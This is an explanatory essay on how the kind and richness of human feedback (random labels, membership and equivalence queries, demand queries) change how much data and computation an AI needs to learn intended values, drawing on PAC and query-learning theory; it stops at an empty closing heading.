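# How Much Richer Human Feedback Can Reduce What an AI Needs to Learn Intended Values

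## What is being learned, and how the need for feedback is counted

Value learning is the problem of having an AI system learn what people want from their feedback. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits the name "value learning problem" to the researcher Nate Soares. Writing the values down instead is difficult for two reasons. People cannot anticipate every situation the system will meet, as *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) points out. They also struggle to state the rules they use. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, observed that people recognise tables easily but find it hard to say how they do it. Moral judgments seem similar, since someone can often tell that a particular action would be wrong without being able to state a rule that covers the next one.

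Feedback takes human attention, which is expensive. Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, estimated that spending on data labelling in 2024 was about 3.1 times the marginal computing cost of training that year's leading models. The estimate is rough, since it adds up the revenues of labelling companies and counts only the computing for final training runs. Spending may also understate how scarce this attention is. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, argues that hurried evaluators often do worst on the judgments that matter most for safety, because an answer can be both fluent and subtly misleading. So it matters how much feedback a learner needs, and whether it would need less of some other kind. Researchers in learning theory, the branch of computer science that proves bounds on the data and computing time a learner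 needs, have studied both questions since the 1980s.

In this theory, a learner tries to find a target, which is the rule, reward function or set of values that the teacher (whoever supplies the feedback) has in mind. The learner starts with a hypothesis class, written C, which is the set of candidate targets, or hypotheses, that it considers. A hypothesis is consistent if it agrees with all the feedback so far, and the learner makes progress by shrinking the set of consistent hypotheses, often called the version space. Most of the theorems assume a realizable setting, in which some hypothesis in C fits all of the teacher's feedback.

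For human values, much work must be done before that assumption holds. Researchers on value inference separate the tasks of identifying which values bear on a decision, estimating how a person ranks them, and aggregating the values of different people. The theorems below concern estimation for a single teacher, after someone has chosen the features used to express the answer.

### The three-condition rule

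Suppose an assistant describes every action it might take by twenty yes/no features, such as whether the action is reversible, whether the user has agreed to it, and whether it discloses private data. The teacher considers an action acceptable exactly when it is reversible, the user has agreed to it, and it discloses no private data. The other seventeen features make no difference.

The learner knows neither which features matter nor how many. Each of the 20 features could be required to be true, required to be false, or irrelevant, so there are 3^20 = 3,486,784,401 possible rules. Singling out one rule takes 31.7 bits of information, the base-2 logarithm of that number.

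How much the first label narrows down the rules depends on the teacher's answer. If the teacher accepts an action, the rule cannot require any value that the action lacks. This eliminates one of the three possibilities for each feature and leaves about a million (2^20) of the 3.5 billion rules. If the teacher refuses the action, only those million rules are eliminated, and the other 99.97% remain.

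The same rule is also a simple reward function, which scores states, actions or whole courses of action by how good they are. It gives 1 to an acceptable action and 0 to any other. Such scores can be used to measure regret, the value a learner loses over a period compared with acting on the target from the start. An assistant that takes twelve unacceptable actions before it settles on the rule, each time with an acceptable one available, has a regret of twelve. A learner can need little feedback and still have high regret if its early actions lose a lot of value.

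### Random labelled cases

In the simplest form of feedback, the teacher labels a stream of cases acceptable or unacceptable, and neither the teacher nor the learner chooses the cases. Valiant's 1984 paper founded the standard account of this setting, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. Cases are drawn independently from a fixed probability distribution. The error of a hypothesis is the probability that it disagrees with the target on a new case from that distribution. A learner succeeds if, for every target in the class and every distribution, its hypothesis has error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. "Approximately" refers to ε and "probably" to δ. The sample complexity is the number of cases the learner needs to succeed.

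For a finite class, Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, give a proof of a few lines. Take a hypothesis whose error exceeds ε. A single random case fails to expose it with probability less than 1 − ε, and m independent cases all fail to expose it with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). The class contains at most |C| such bad hypotheses, so the probability that any of them is still consistent after m cases is at most |C|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no larger than δ and solving for m gives

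m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|C| + ln(1/δ)).

Any learner that outputs a consistent hypothesis then meets the standard. In the running example, ln|C| is 21.97. For 1% error with 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is 3.00 and the bound is 2,497, so about 2,500 random labelled cases are enough to choose among 3.5 billion rules. The bound depends on the logarithm of the number of rules, so doubling that number would add only about 70 cases.

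The figure covers every distribution, so it is pessimistic for easy ones. A method of Valiant's, described in *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988), shows by how much. The learner lists all forty possible requirements (each feature true, each feature false) and, whenever the teacher accepts an action, removes those that the action violates. Suppose the features are independent coin flips. The first accepted action leaves the three real requirements and seventeen spurious ones, and each further acceptance removes each remaining spurious one with probability one half. After ten acceptances, the chance that any spurious requirement survives is about 3%, and if none does, the learner has the exact rule. One random action in eight is acceptable, so ten acceptances take about eighty cases on average. Unfavourable distributions can require more cases. A lower bound proved by Blumer and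 colleagues implies that no learner can guarantee 1% error with 95% confidence on every distribution from fewer than about 300 cases.

The guarantee is only of approximate correctness, and for values the remaining errors can be serious. Suppose that only one case in 200 discloses private data. A hypothesis that ignores privacy but gets the other two conditions right errs on at most 0.5% of cases, which is within the 1% allowance. PAC error measures how often mistakes occur in the stream of cases, not how bad they are. An assistant that later chooses its own actions may also meet the rare cases far more often than they occurred in the stream. Exact identification, which Angluin requires when the learner puts questions to the teacher, allows no errors. Several of the best-known counts for questions and for teaching are for exact identification, so comparing them with the 2,500 compares a stricter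 goal with a looser one.

Counting hypotheses fails when there are infinitely many. The usual replacement is the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, which is the size of the largest set of cases that the class can label in every possible way. In the running example, suppose there are twenty actions, the first with only feature 1 false, the second with only feature 2 false, and so on. A rule can refuse any subset of these actions and accept the rest by requiring only the corresponding features to be true. The VC dimension is therefore at least 20, and Natschläger and Schmitt prove in *Exact VC-Dimension of Boolean Monomials* that no larger set can be labeled in every possible way.

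Blumer and colleagues show that a class is learnable in the PAC sense exactly when its VC dimension d is finite. Their general formula gives a loose bound here, about 165,000 cases, and the simple count gives a much smaller one. The best possible order of growth in the number of examples is now known to be (d + ln(1/δ))/ε. *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, by Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues, proved that no learner can do better, and Steve Hanneke's *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015) proved that a learner can achieve it. A cleverer algorithm can therefore save little feedback when the labels are passive and the target is realizable. Larger savings have to come from a smaller class or from another kind of access to the teacher.

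None of this limits computing time. Valiant treated feedback and computation separately from the start. In his terms, a "learning protocol" fixes how information reaches the learner, and a "deduction procedure" turns it into a rule. Sample complexity and query complexity (the number of questions the learner must ask to reach its goal) belong to the protocol, and computational complexity belongs to the procedure. Striking items off a list of forty takes far less computation than checking 3.5 billion rules one by one, though both can use the same labels. For other classes, there may be no fast method. Høgsgaard (2025), in *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning*, notes that the earlier learners with optimal sample complexity rely on a subroutine that finds the hypothesis with the fewest errors on the sample, so their running time depends on how hard that search is.

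A teacher's values may also lie outside the hypothesis class. The learner can then only aim to get within ε of the best hypothesis in the class, and the classical guarantee requires on the order of d/ε² cases. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies a version that suits a teacher with consistent but complicated values: the same case always gets the same label, by a rule the class does not contain. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its bound reduces the dependence on accuracy back to 1/ε, but adds a factor that grows with the cube root of the class's diameter, the largest number of cases on which two hypotheses differ. In the twenty-feature class that cube root is about 100, so the bound improves on the classical one only at fine accuracies. Even then, more labels do not make up for a poor choice of features, except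 on the particular cases the learner has memorised.

### A floor under the number of answers

How far could another kind of feedback bring the count down? Suppose each answer takes one of k possible values and the learner stops after q answers. At most k^q different sequences of answers can occur. The learner's conclusion depends on nothing else, so it can reach at most k^q conclusions, and to identify every target in the class it needs k^q ≥ |C|. Hence

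q ≥ log|C| / log k

in the worst case. Put in terms of information, an answer with k possible values carries at most log2 k bits on average. With yes/no answers, such as replies to a membership query (a question about one case), the running example needs at least 32. If each answer could name one of the twenty features, the floor would drop to 8.

It is only a lower bound, which a learner reaches when every question splits the remaining hypotheses evenly among the possible answers. A first question about a single action splits them far less evenly, as the 99.97% above shows. Random labels have the same problem, since most of them confirm what nearly all the remaining hypotheses already predicted.

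Needing fewer interactions is different from needing less information. A teacher who could state the whole rule in a sentence would need only one interaction, but the sentence would still have to convey 31.7 bits, and the teacher would have to be able to formulate it. Valiant deliberately excluded such teachers from his model, because dictating a program step by step is programming. Prior knowledge does reduce the information needed. If the learner is told that exactly three features matter, 9,120 rules remain, or 13.2 bits. The minimum number of yes/no answers falls from 32 to 14, and the number of random cases in the PAC bound falls from about 2,500 to about 1,200. But that knowledge must also be obtained, and if it is wrong, the intended rule is no longer among those the learner considers.

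An interaction can also carry much less information than its format allows. A person choosing between two options sends a one-bit message, but if they barely looked, it may carry almost no information about what they value. Xing proves a version of the counting bound for noisy answers. For M equally likely hypotheses, the probability of picking the wrong one is at least 1 − (Σd_t + ln 2)/ln M, where d_t is an upper limit on how well answer t can distinguish any two hypotheses. With 3^20 hypotheses and a 5% chance of error, the sum has to reach about 29 bits, which could take a few careful answers or thousands of careless ones.

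Xing also reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people judged, over 31,854 trials, which of two bars lay closer to a target angle. A single choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. At 0.33 bits an answer, 31.7 bits would take nearly a hundred answers instead of 32. Judging bars differs greatly from judging values, so the figures illustrate the point but don't measure it for value learning. They do show that recording more about the same interaction can yield information without asking more questions.

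### Learning a single number

The differences between kinds of access are clearest when the target is a single number. Suppose an assistant may make purchases up to a limit that only the user knows, between 0 and 1,000 dollars, and that possible purchases are spread evenly over that range. The VC dimension is 1, because no limit permits a larger purchase while forbidding a smaller one. It stays at 1 however many limits are possible, which the lecture slides *VC Examples* illustrate with thresholds of this kind.

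With random purchases, the learner can set its limit at the largest purchase the user has accepted. If the true limit is at least ten dollars, the learner's error exceeds 1% only when no purchase has fallen in the ten dollars just below the true limit. The probability of this after m purchases is 0.99^m, which drops below 5% when m is about 300. In general, the number of labels needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε.

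A learner that chooses its questions can ask about 500 dollars, then about 250 or 750 depending on the reply, and halve the range each time. Seven questions narrow the range to less than eight dollars, and in general about log2(1/ε) questions suffice. The lecture slides *Active Learning*, which draw on material by Sanjoy Dasgupta, give these two rates. *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012) compares them with the case of a helpful teacher, where the learner needs two examples. If limits come in whole dollars, the user can show that 437 is acceptable and 438 is not.

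Two labels carry at most two bits, yet the two examples identified one limit among a thousand, which takes about ten bits. The counting bound still holds because the teacher also conveys information by choosing which purchases to show. Each example consists of an amount and a label, so it has about two thousand possible values. In principle, a teacher and learner could use this choice as a private code. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, rule out such codes by requiring that the examples lead every consistent learner to the target. The pair 437 and 438 meets this requirement because only one limit fits both examples. But the user has to know the limit to the dollar before choosing them. Someone who can only judge purchases as they come up could answer the seven questions but could not choose the two examples.

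## Questions and counterexamples: query learning since the 1980s

Seven questions could locate a spending limit about as well as 300 random labels because the learner chose what to ask. From the beginning, the theory let learners ask questions. In Valiant's 1984 model, the learner can call two routines. EXAMPLES returns a random case that the target accepts, and ORACLE reports whether a case the learner chooses is acceptable. Valiant suggested that the oracle might be a human expert, a database of past observations or a deduction system. Dana Angluin then worked out what other questions a learner could ask a teacher and how many of each it would need. Her papers from 1987 to 1990 founded the field now called query learning.

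### Six kinds of question

Angluin illustrates her query types with poker. A case is a pair of hands, and the target is the set of pairs in which the first hand beats the second. In a membership query, the learner asks about a single case, such as whether a pair of twos beats a pair of jacks. In the other five types, the learner asks about a whole set of cases, and a teacher who answers "no" must also return a case that proves it. The table applies these types to one of Angluin's sets, called L here, which contains all pairs of hands in which the first hand has two or three cards of equal value.

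| Query | Question | Case that could come with a "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Is this case in the target? | None |
| Equivalence | Is L exactly the target? | A pair of twos losing to a pair of jacks |
| Subset | Is all of L in the target? | A pair of twos losing to a pair of jacks |
| Superset | Is all of the target in L? | A queen-high hand beating a jack-high hand |
| Disjointness | Do L and the target have no case in common? | A pair of jacks beating a pair of twos |
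| Exhaustiveness | Is every case in L or in the target? | A jack-high hand losing to a queen-high hand |

The teacher may return any valid counterexample, so a method has to work even with the least informative one. If the teacher chooses helpful counterexamples, the method can do better than the bounds below.

### From log N queries to N − 1

If the learner may propose any set of cases, including sets outside the hypothesis class, Angluin's majority-vote strategy finds the target among N hypotheses in at most log2 N equivalence queries. Each time, the learner proposes the set of cases that more than half of the remaining hypotheses accept. A counterexample is a case where the target disagrees with the majority, so the learner can discard every hypothesis that agrees with the majority there, which is at least half of those remaining. For the 3.5 billion rules of the running example, 31 queries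 are enough.

The strategy has practical problems. Angluin notes that keeping an explicit list of the remaining hypotheses is infeasible in most domains. The majority set may also have no short description, in which case the teacher would have to judge a rule too long to write down.

The count changes completely if the learner may propose only members of the class and each member accepts exactly one string of n zeros and ones. Angluin's proof uses an adversary, a teacher who has not fixed the target and always gives the reply that rules out the fewest hypotheses. If the learner asks whether string x is acceptable, the adversary says no. If the learner proposes the set {x}, or asks whether it is a subset of the target, the adversary says no and returns x as the counterexample. If the learner asks whether {x} and the target are disjoint, the adversary says yes. Each reply eliminates at most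 one string, so the learner may need 2^n − 1 queries, or 1,048,575 when n is 20.

One superset query ends the search. If {x} does not contain the target, the teacher must return an acceptable string other than x, which can only be the hidden string. Angluin (1990) points out in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* that an equivalence query works just as well if the learner may propose the empty set, because the only possible counterexample is again the hidden string. Allowing the learner to propose that nothing is acceptable therefore reduces the number of questions it needs from a million to one.

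Some classes remain hard to learn even with all six query types. Participants in a 1987 seminar at the University of California, Santa Cruz, constructed one with N hypotheses that still requires N − 1 queries if the learner proposes only members of the class. Angluin calls it the "double sunflower".

### Learning a finite automaton

Some rules concern sequences of actions, such as a rule that an assistant may delete a file only after asking. A finite automaton can represent many such rules. It reads symbols one at a time, moves among a fixed number of states, and accepts or rejects depending on the state it ends in. Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) learns any such automaton exactly, using membership and equivalence queries.

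The University of Oxford's *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* traces the algorithm on a small target, which accepts a string of a's and b's when the number of b's leaves a remainder of 3 after division by 4. The learner keeps a list of access words, each leading to a different state of the target, and a list of test words. Two words lead to different states if appending the same test word to both produces different answers.

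Both lists start with only the empty word. Membership queries show that the empty word, a and b are all unacceptable, so the learner has found one state and proposes an automaton that accepts nothing. The teacher returns the counterexample bbb.

The learner now searches for the step where its automaton went wrong. In that automaton, reading one b leads back to the start. If this were correct, dropping the first b from bbb would make no difference, and bb would be acceptable too. A membership query shows that bb is not acceptable, so b leads to a new state, which the test word bb distinguishes from the start. The learner builds a two-state automaton, but this also accepts nothing, so the teacher can return bbb again. This time the search shows that bb leads to a third state, and the learner adds b as a test word. After filling in the remaining answers, it finds that bbb matches none of the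 three states and must lead to a fourth.

| Access word | With nothing added | With b added | With bb added |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | no | no | no |
| b | no | no | yes |
| bb | no | yes | no |
| bbb | yes | no | no |

All four rows differ, and adding an a or a b to any access word gives a row that is already there. The rows therefore determine an automaton completely, and the teacher accepts it on the third equivalence query. (The 1987 version, for which *Learning Automata* (2024) gives pseudocode, adds every prefix of a counterexample to the table and does not search for the faulty step.)

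For a target with m states, k symbols and counterexamples of length at most n, the algorithm needs at most m equivalence queries, because each counterexample reveals at least one new state. Searching the counterexamples takes about m log2 n membership queries, and filling in the table takes at most m²(k + 1). These bounds are polynomial, which meets the theory's standard for efficiency, but they can exceed the number of queries a person would be willing to answer. For an automaton with 100 states and two symbols, filling in the table can take up to 30,000 queries.

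### Why neither kind of query is enough alone

Membership queries are not enough by themselves to learn automata efficiently. An automaton that works like a combination lock, accepting one string of twenty zeros and ones and nothing else, needs only 22 states. A learner that can ask only whether individual strings are accepted may have to try over a million of them. If it can also make equivalence queries, it can propose the automaton that accepts nothing and receive the accepted string as the counterexample.

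Equivalence queries alone fail for a subtler reason, which Angluin established in 1990. Her argument is easiest to see for DNF formulas, which are rules that list alternative sets of conditions, such as "the user has agreed and the action is reversible, or there is an emergency and a supervisor approves". Angluin constructs a large family of possible targets, nearly all of which reject any given case with few true features, and nearly all of which accept any given case with few false ones. She then proves that every reasonably short formula breaks this pattern by accepting some case with few true features or rejecting some case with few false ones.

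The adversary returns that exceptional case, where nearly every target in the family disagrees with the learner's hypothesis. The counterexample therefore rules out the hypothesis but only a tiny fraction of the family. Angluin calls such a case an approximate fingerprint. For any polynomial number of queries, the adversary can choose a family in which more than half the targets remain possible. Majority vote would succeed, but the learner cannot propose the majority set because it has no short formula. Angluin proves the same result for finite automata.

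A learner that can use both kinds of query can learn DNF formulas whose conditions only require features to be true. In Angluin's method, adapted from one of Valiant's, the learner starts by proposing that nothing is acceptable and receives an acceptable case as a counterexample. It removes that case's true features one at a time, asking after each removal whether the case is still acceptable, and puts back any feature whose removal makes it unacceptable. The remaining features form one complete alternative, which the learner adds to its hypothesis before repeating the process. For m alternatives and n features, the method takes at most m + 1 equivalence queries and mn membership queries.

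The counterexample gives the learner an acceptable case that it might never have found by guessing, and the membership queries then show which features of the case matter. If the teacher only says that a hypothesis is wrong, without giving a counterexample, the learner loses this advantage. In one class that Angluin describes, with forty features and 21 alternatives per rule, the learner may then need over a million queries, even if it can still make membership queries.

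These lower bounds need no unproven assumptions about computation, but they depend on how the learner must express its proposals. They also leave open whether the learner could find an approximately correct rule. Researchers later looked for a single number that would measure how many queries a class requires, as the VC dimension does for randomly drawn labeled examples. *Queries Revisited* (Angluin, 2001) surveys eight candidates.

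### The three-condition rule

For the running example, the learner can use the strike-out method of the previous section with counterexamples in place of random acceptances. It starts with the hypothesis that all forty requirements apply, so it refuses every action. The first counterexample removes twenty requirements, and each later one removes at least one of the seventeen spurious requirements that remain, so the learner has the exact rule after at most 18 counterexamples. Angluin shows that this procedure is equivalent to majority vote but doesn't require listing billions of rules.

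Every counterexample here is an acceptable action that the learner would have refused. The hypothesis is never too permissive, because the learner drops a requirement only after the teacher accepts an action that violates it. A user would therefore need to notice only when the assistant was too cautious.

A learner that knows one acceptable action can identify the rule with 20 membership queries. It changes one feature of that action at a time and asks whether the result is still acceptable. If the answer is no, the rule requires that feature's original value. If the answer is yes, the feature is irrelevant. No method based on yes/no answers can guarantee fewer questions, since about a million (2^20) rules are consistent with one accepted action.

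Finding the first acceptable action may take most of the questions. With three conditions, one action in eight is acceptable, so a learner that asks about random actions needs eight tries on average and about 28 questions in all. (The floor of 32 given earlier is higher because it applies to the hardest rules in the class.) Each further condition doubles the average number of tries. If a rule may name all twenty features, only one of 1,048,576 actions may be acceptable, and the learner is back to guessing a combination, which can take up to 2^20 − 1 questions. For most everyday tasks, though, a user could supply an acceptable action from experience.

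Angluin describes a method by Raymond Board that avoids the search by using a more general kind of question, the disjointness query. Here, the learner would ask forty questions such as "Is any irreversible action ever acceptable?" and "Is any action that discloses private data ever acceptable?" Each "never" gives one requirement, and the answers determine the rule without any example. People do talk about values in these terms, but a correct "never" requires the teacher to have considered every exception, which is much harder than judging one action.

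### Can a person answer an equivalence query about values?

In the running example, a teacher who answers "yes" to an equivalence query has to be right about 1,048,576 actions. A rule with three conditions is short enough to read, but the teacher may not foresee all its consequences. Someone shown "reversible, and the user has agreed" could easily approve it without thinking of privacy. If the hypothesis is a neural network, there may be no readable rule. Angluin herself doubted that a domain expert could answer equivalence queries correctly.

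Counterexamples can also turn up through use. Angluin gives the example of Ehud Shapiro's system for debugging programs in the language Prolog, which assumes that someone will eventually notice if the program is wrong. Users of an assistant might likewise report its mistakes. But the absence of complaints is weaker evidence than a "yes", since users may miss a mistake or never encounter the situation that would produce it.

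Membership queries are easier for people, but a learner that changes one feature at a time may construct cases that make no sense. Angluin's example is a system for diagnosing tumours, which would have to generate artificial X-rays showing just the features it wants to ask about. A wrong answer can also cause a lasting error. If a user absent-mindedly accepts the version of an action that discloses private data, the 20-question method drops the privacy requirement and never returns to it. Angluin expected that, in practice, answers to every type of query would contain errors, some random and others reflecting a consistent bias.

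Her substitute for equivalence queries is random testing. Instead of asking whether a hypothesis is correct, the learner draws labelled cases at random and compares them with it. A disagreement serves as the counterexample. If there is none, the learner proceeds as if the teacher had said "yes". In place of the i-th equivalence query it draws

q_i = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

cases. By the same calculation as for random labels, a hypothesis with error above ε passes this test with probability at most δ/2^i. These probabilities add up to at most δ over all the tests, so the learner meets the PAC standard.

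For 1% error with 95% confidence, the first test takes 369 cases and the nineteenth takes 1,617. Nineteen tests could require nearly 19,000 labels if every counterexample appeared at the end of its test, while about 2,500 random labels are enough for any consistent learner in this example. So with testing, the teacher no longer has to judge whole rules, but the method loses the feedback savings that made equivalence queries attractive.

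It also gives up most of the protection against rare errors. A hypothesis that is wrong on one case in 1,000 passes the first test 69% of the time, whereas a teacher who could answer the equivalence query would reject it immediately. The extreme case is the hidden string, which Angluin shows can be learned approximately from a number of random labels proportional to n, even though learning it exactly can take 2^n − 1 equivalence queries. This is possible because a learner that outputs the wrong string still meets the approximate standard if the acceptable string hardly ever occurs.

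### Learning without wrong approvals

Valiant's original model was stricter than this about one kind of error. His learner sees only acceptable cases, may ask membership queries, and must output a hypothesis that never accepts a case the target rejects. The hypothesis may reject up to a fraction ε of the acceptable cases, and the learner, like a PAC learner, may fail altogether with a small probability. Textbooks usually credit his paper with the PAC model, which allows errors in both directions. Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026), in *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?*, were the first to determine which classes are learnable in the original model. They count only examples and queries, not computing time.

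Their answer uses a kind of certificate. Given any collection of acceptable cases that fits some rule in the class, the learner asks membership queries, choosing each in light of earlier answers, until every rule that fits the answers accepts the whole collection. The learner then approves only the cases that all the remaining rules accept. Since the target is one of those rules, the learner never approves a wrong case. A class over d yes/no features is learnable exactly when the number of questions needed for a certificate is always at most polynomial in d. If certificates need at most q questions, the learner needs on the order of (dq + log(1/δ))/ε examples and questions.

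The three-condition rule passes easily. The learner can certify any collection of acceptable actions with at most 21 questions about actions in the collection. It asks about one action and then, for each feature that varies across the collection, about another action where that feature has a different value from the first. Any rule that accepts all of these must ignore the features that vary, so it also accepts the rest of the collection. The learner doesn't need questions for this class, since using acceptable examples to strike out requirements already produces a hypothesis that is never too permissive.

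A class that looks much simpler fails. Suppose that either every action is acceptable or exactly one unknown action is forbidden. The VC dimension is 1, so a PAC learner needs few labels. But if the learner must never approve the forbidden action, any action it has neither seen nor asked about could be the forbidden one. With twenty features and acceptable actions drawn uniformly, it would have to check the great majority of a million actions. This is discouraging for an assistant whose user has one absolute but unstated prohibition. The guarantee becomes practical only if the assistant knows more about what the prohibition could be or may refuse far more of the acceptable actions.

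Questions extend what a learner can achieve under this standard. Some rules, for example, add up weighted features and accept a case when the total passes a cutoff. With two or more numerical features, no learner can meet the standard for these rules from acceptable examples alone, but Hanneke and colleagues give a method that succeeds with membership queries. With two features, the learner draws triangles around the examples and asks about the corners. If the teacher accepts all three corners of a triangle, everything inside it must be acceptable, because the acceptable region lies on one side of a straight line. At least one of the triangles the learner tries will have all three corners accepted.

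The method does not carry over to yes/no features because it depends on asking about intermediate cases, which only numerical features have. With yes/no features, weighted rules can forbid any single combination while allowing all the others, which recreates the unknown prohibition. Whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for the numerical version remains open.

### Learning what buyers want

Economists and computer scientists faced the same problems in combinatorial auctions, where buyers bid on bundles of items. A left shoe may be worth little without the right one, so with n items for sale, a buyer may have a separate value for each of the 2^n − 1 possible bundles. Blum, Jackson and colleagues (2004) connected this problem to Angluin's in *Preference Elicitation and Query Learning*. A value query, "How much would you pay for this bundle?", is a membership query with a number for an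 answer. Blum and colleagues considered equivalence queries "quite unnatural" in this setting.

The auctioneer also has a different goal from Angluin's learner. It only needs to find the allocation with the highest total value, so it can ignore preferences that do not affect that choice. Blum and colleagues show how large the difference in queries can be. Suppose a buyer is satisfied by any bundle of at least a certain size, except one bundle of exactly that size. With twenty items, learning the exception can take at least 167,960 value queries. Finding the best division between two such buyers takes fewer than ten, because the auctioneer can find the required size by repeatedly halving the range of possible sizes, then try a second bundle in case the first was the exception. An unknown exception therefore adds few queries when the system needs only one good option. It was a serious problem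 in the earlier example because the learner had to approve nearly everything acceptable.

This does not always help. In another of their constructions, the items form a square grid. One buyer wants any complete row and the other any complete column, but every row shares an item with every column, so they cannot both be satisfied this way. Each buyer would also accept one other bundle. Coin flips divide the items into these two bundles, and this hidden split is the only way to satisfy both buyers. With 400 items, finding it takes about half a million value queries on average.

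Auctioneers can also use demand queries, in which they quote prices and ask what the buyer would purchase. One demand query can replace very many value queries. Suppose one buyer values each item independently and the other has arbitrary preferences. The auctioneer asks the first buyer for the value of each of the n items, then quotes those values to the other buyer as prices and asks which items that buyer would take. This gives the best allocation in n + 1 questions. In the grid example, however, Blum and colleagues prove that the auctioneer still needs exponentially many queries as long as each item has its own price and a bundle costs the sum of those prices.

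In *Applying Learning Algorithms to Preference Elicitation*, Lahaie and Parkes (2004) removed this obstacle by allowing a separate price for each bundle, which lets demand queries stand in for equivalence queries. Suppose the learner estimates that a tent is worth 100 dollars to a buyer, with or without a stove. It offers the tent for 60 dollars or both items for 75, and predicts that the buyer will take the tent alone. If the buyer prefers both, the stove must add more than 15 dollars of value, so the learner is wrong about at least one of the two bundles. Two value queries, one for each bundle, show where the estimate is wrong and so provide the counterexample. The buyer doesn't have to review the learner's full estimate of their preferences to find the error.

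Lahaie and Parkes use this to turn any efficient algorithm that uses membership and equivalence queries into an auction method. For a buyer who wants any one of t listed bundles from m items, the underlying algorithm takes t + 1 equivalence queries and at most tm membership queries. The auction can stop sooner, because once every buyer accepts its proposed bundle at the quoted prices, the allocation is optimal even if the learner is still wrong about other bundles.

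An assistant could similarly propose the plan that its current hypothesis ranks highest and ask whether the user would prefer another. But the proof requires buyers to answer honestly, put a monetary value on every bundle, and find the best offer in a price list that may be long. Many human values have no obvious price, and a user who accepts a plan may have failed to think of a better one.

Some preference models do not use prices. A conditional preference network represents statements such as "if the message is urgent, I prefer a phone call to an email", and a learner can ask the user whether one outcome is better than another. *Learning Conditional Preference Networks with Queries* shows that, as with automata, equivalence queries alone cannot efficiently identify networks that have no circular dependencies, but a learner that also asks about pairs of outcomes differing in a single feature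 can. The number of queries grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, so many irrelevant features add little to the user's work.

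## Limits that questions do not remove: computation and communication

The counts so far measure the teacher's work. The learner also has to work out what the answers imply. For some targets, this would take longer than any computer could run, even when a modest number of answers is enough to determine the target.

Encryption is the standard example. Suppose a rule accepts exactly the messages that decrypt to 1 under a secret key of 2,048 bits. There are at most 2^2048 such rules, so by the formula for random cases, about 142,000 labelled messages are enough for 1% error with 95% confidence. But the learner still has to find a key that fits them, and trying keys one by one would take far too long. If the learner also has the matching public key, which lets anyone encrypt, it needs no labels in principle, because a properly encrypted message decrypts in only one way. The public key therefore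 determines every answer, but the learner doesn't have enough computing time to work the answers out.

### Hiding a rule from questions

Angluin and Kharitonov's *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* (1991) turned this into a limit on learning with questions. Their learner sees random labelled cases, asks membership queries, and then predicts the label of one new case, without having to write down a rule. If a learner can identify a class efficiently with membership and equivalence queries, as L* does for automata, it can also predict in this sense. So wherever prediction is infeasible, exact learning with both kinds of query is infeasible too.

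The proof shows how a learner could be used to break encryption. In a chosen-ciphertext attack, the attacker can have any strings decrypted, then receives a freshly encrypted bit and must guess it without further decryptions. If the target is the set of strings that decrypt to 1, a membership query is a request for a decryption. The attacker can also create labelled examples by encrypting random bits with the public key. A learner that predicted correctly three times in four would therefore break the encryption. If the encryption withstands such attacks, no efficient learner exists for any class that contains the decryption rules.

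Decryption fits into surprisingly simple classes. Angluin and Kharitonov's list includes Boolean formulas, unions or intersections of finite automata, and threshold circuits of some fixed depth, which are layered networks of units that switch on when enough of their inputs are on, much like small neural networks. The result needs any one of three assumptions:

- Nobody can efficiently tell whether a number is a square modulo a large composite number.
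- Nobody can efficiently invert RSA encryption.
- Nobody can efficiently factor Blum integers, which are products of two primes that each leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4.

All three are unproven, and a fast factoring method would refute them all at once. A large enough quantum computer would provide one.

Intersections matter for values. Suppose a user has ten rules about sequences of actions, such as asking before deleting a file, and a small automaton can represent each rule. L* could learn any one of them. But if the teacher says only whether a sequence satisfies all ten, the target is their intersection. With ten states per rule, an automaton for all ten may need ten billion states. Under the assumptions, no other method is efficient for all such combinations as the number of rules grows.

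Formulas become hard to learn just as abruptly. Learners can handle formulas in which each feature occurs at most once, but formulas in which each feature occurs up to three times are as hard to learn as formulas in general. To show this, Angluin and Kharitonov give every occurrence of a feature its own copy and add a check that the copies agree. If the learner asks about a case where the copies disagree, the answer is "no" whatever the original rule was. Any other question amounts to a question about the original rule, which was already hard to learn.

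For DNF formulas, the rules that list alternative sets of conditions, they use digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature. The construction attaches to every case a signature and a step-by-step record of checking it, and the new rule rejects any case where either is invalid. Random cases arrive properly signed. A case that the learner invents does not, because the learner cannot forge a signature, so the answer is always "no". Its questions can only return labels it already has. (The construction produces formulas of the mirror-image type, CNF, and the result carries over when acceptance and rejection swap places.)

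This argument assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but which no polynomial-size circuit can invert. If they do, either an efficient learner can predict DNF formulas without membership queries, at least when the formula and the distribution are not too complex, or no efficient learner can predict them even with such queries. The argument does not establish which. It also does not affect the efficient method for DNF formulas whose conditions only require features to be true. Angluin and Kharitonov left open whether questions help when the learner can generate typical cases itself. The learner cannot do that here because it cannot sign them.

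### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

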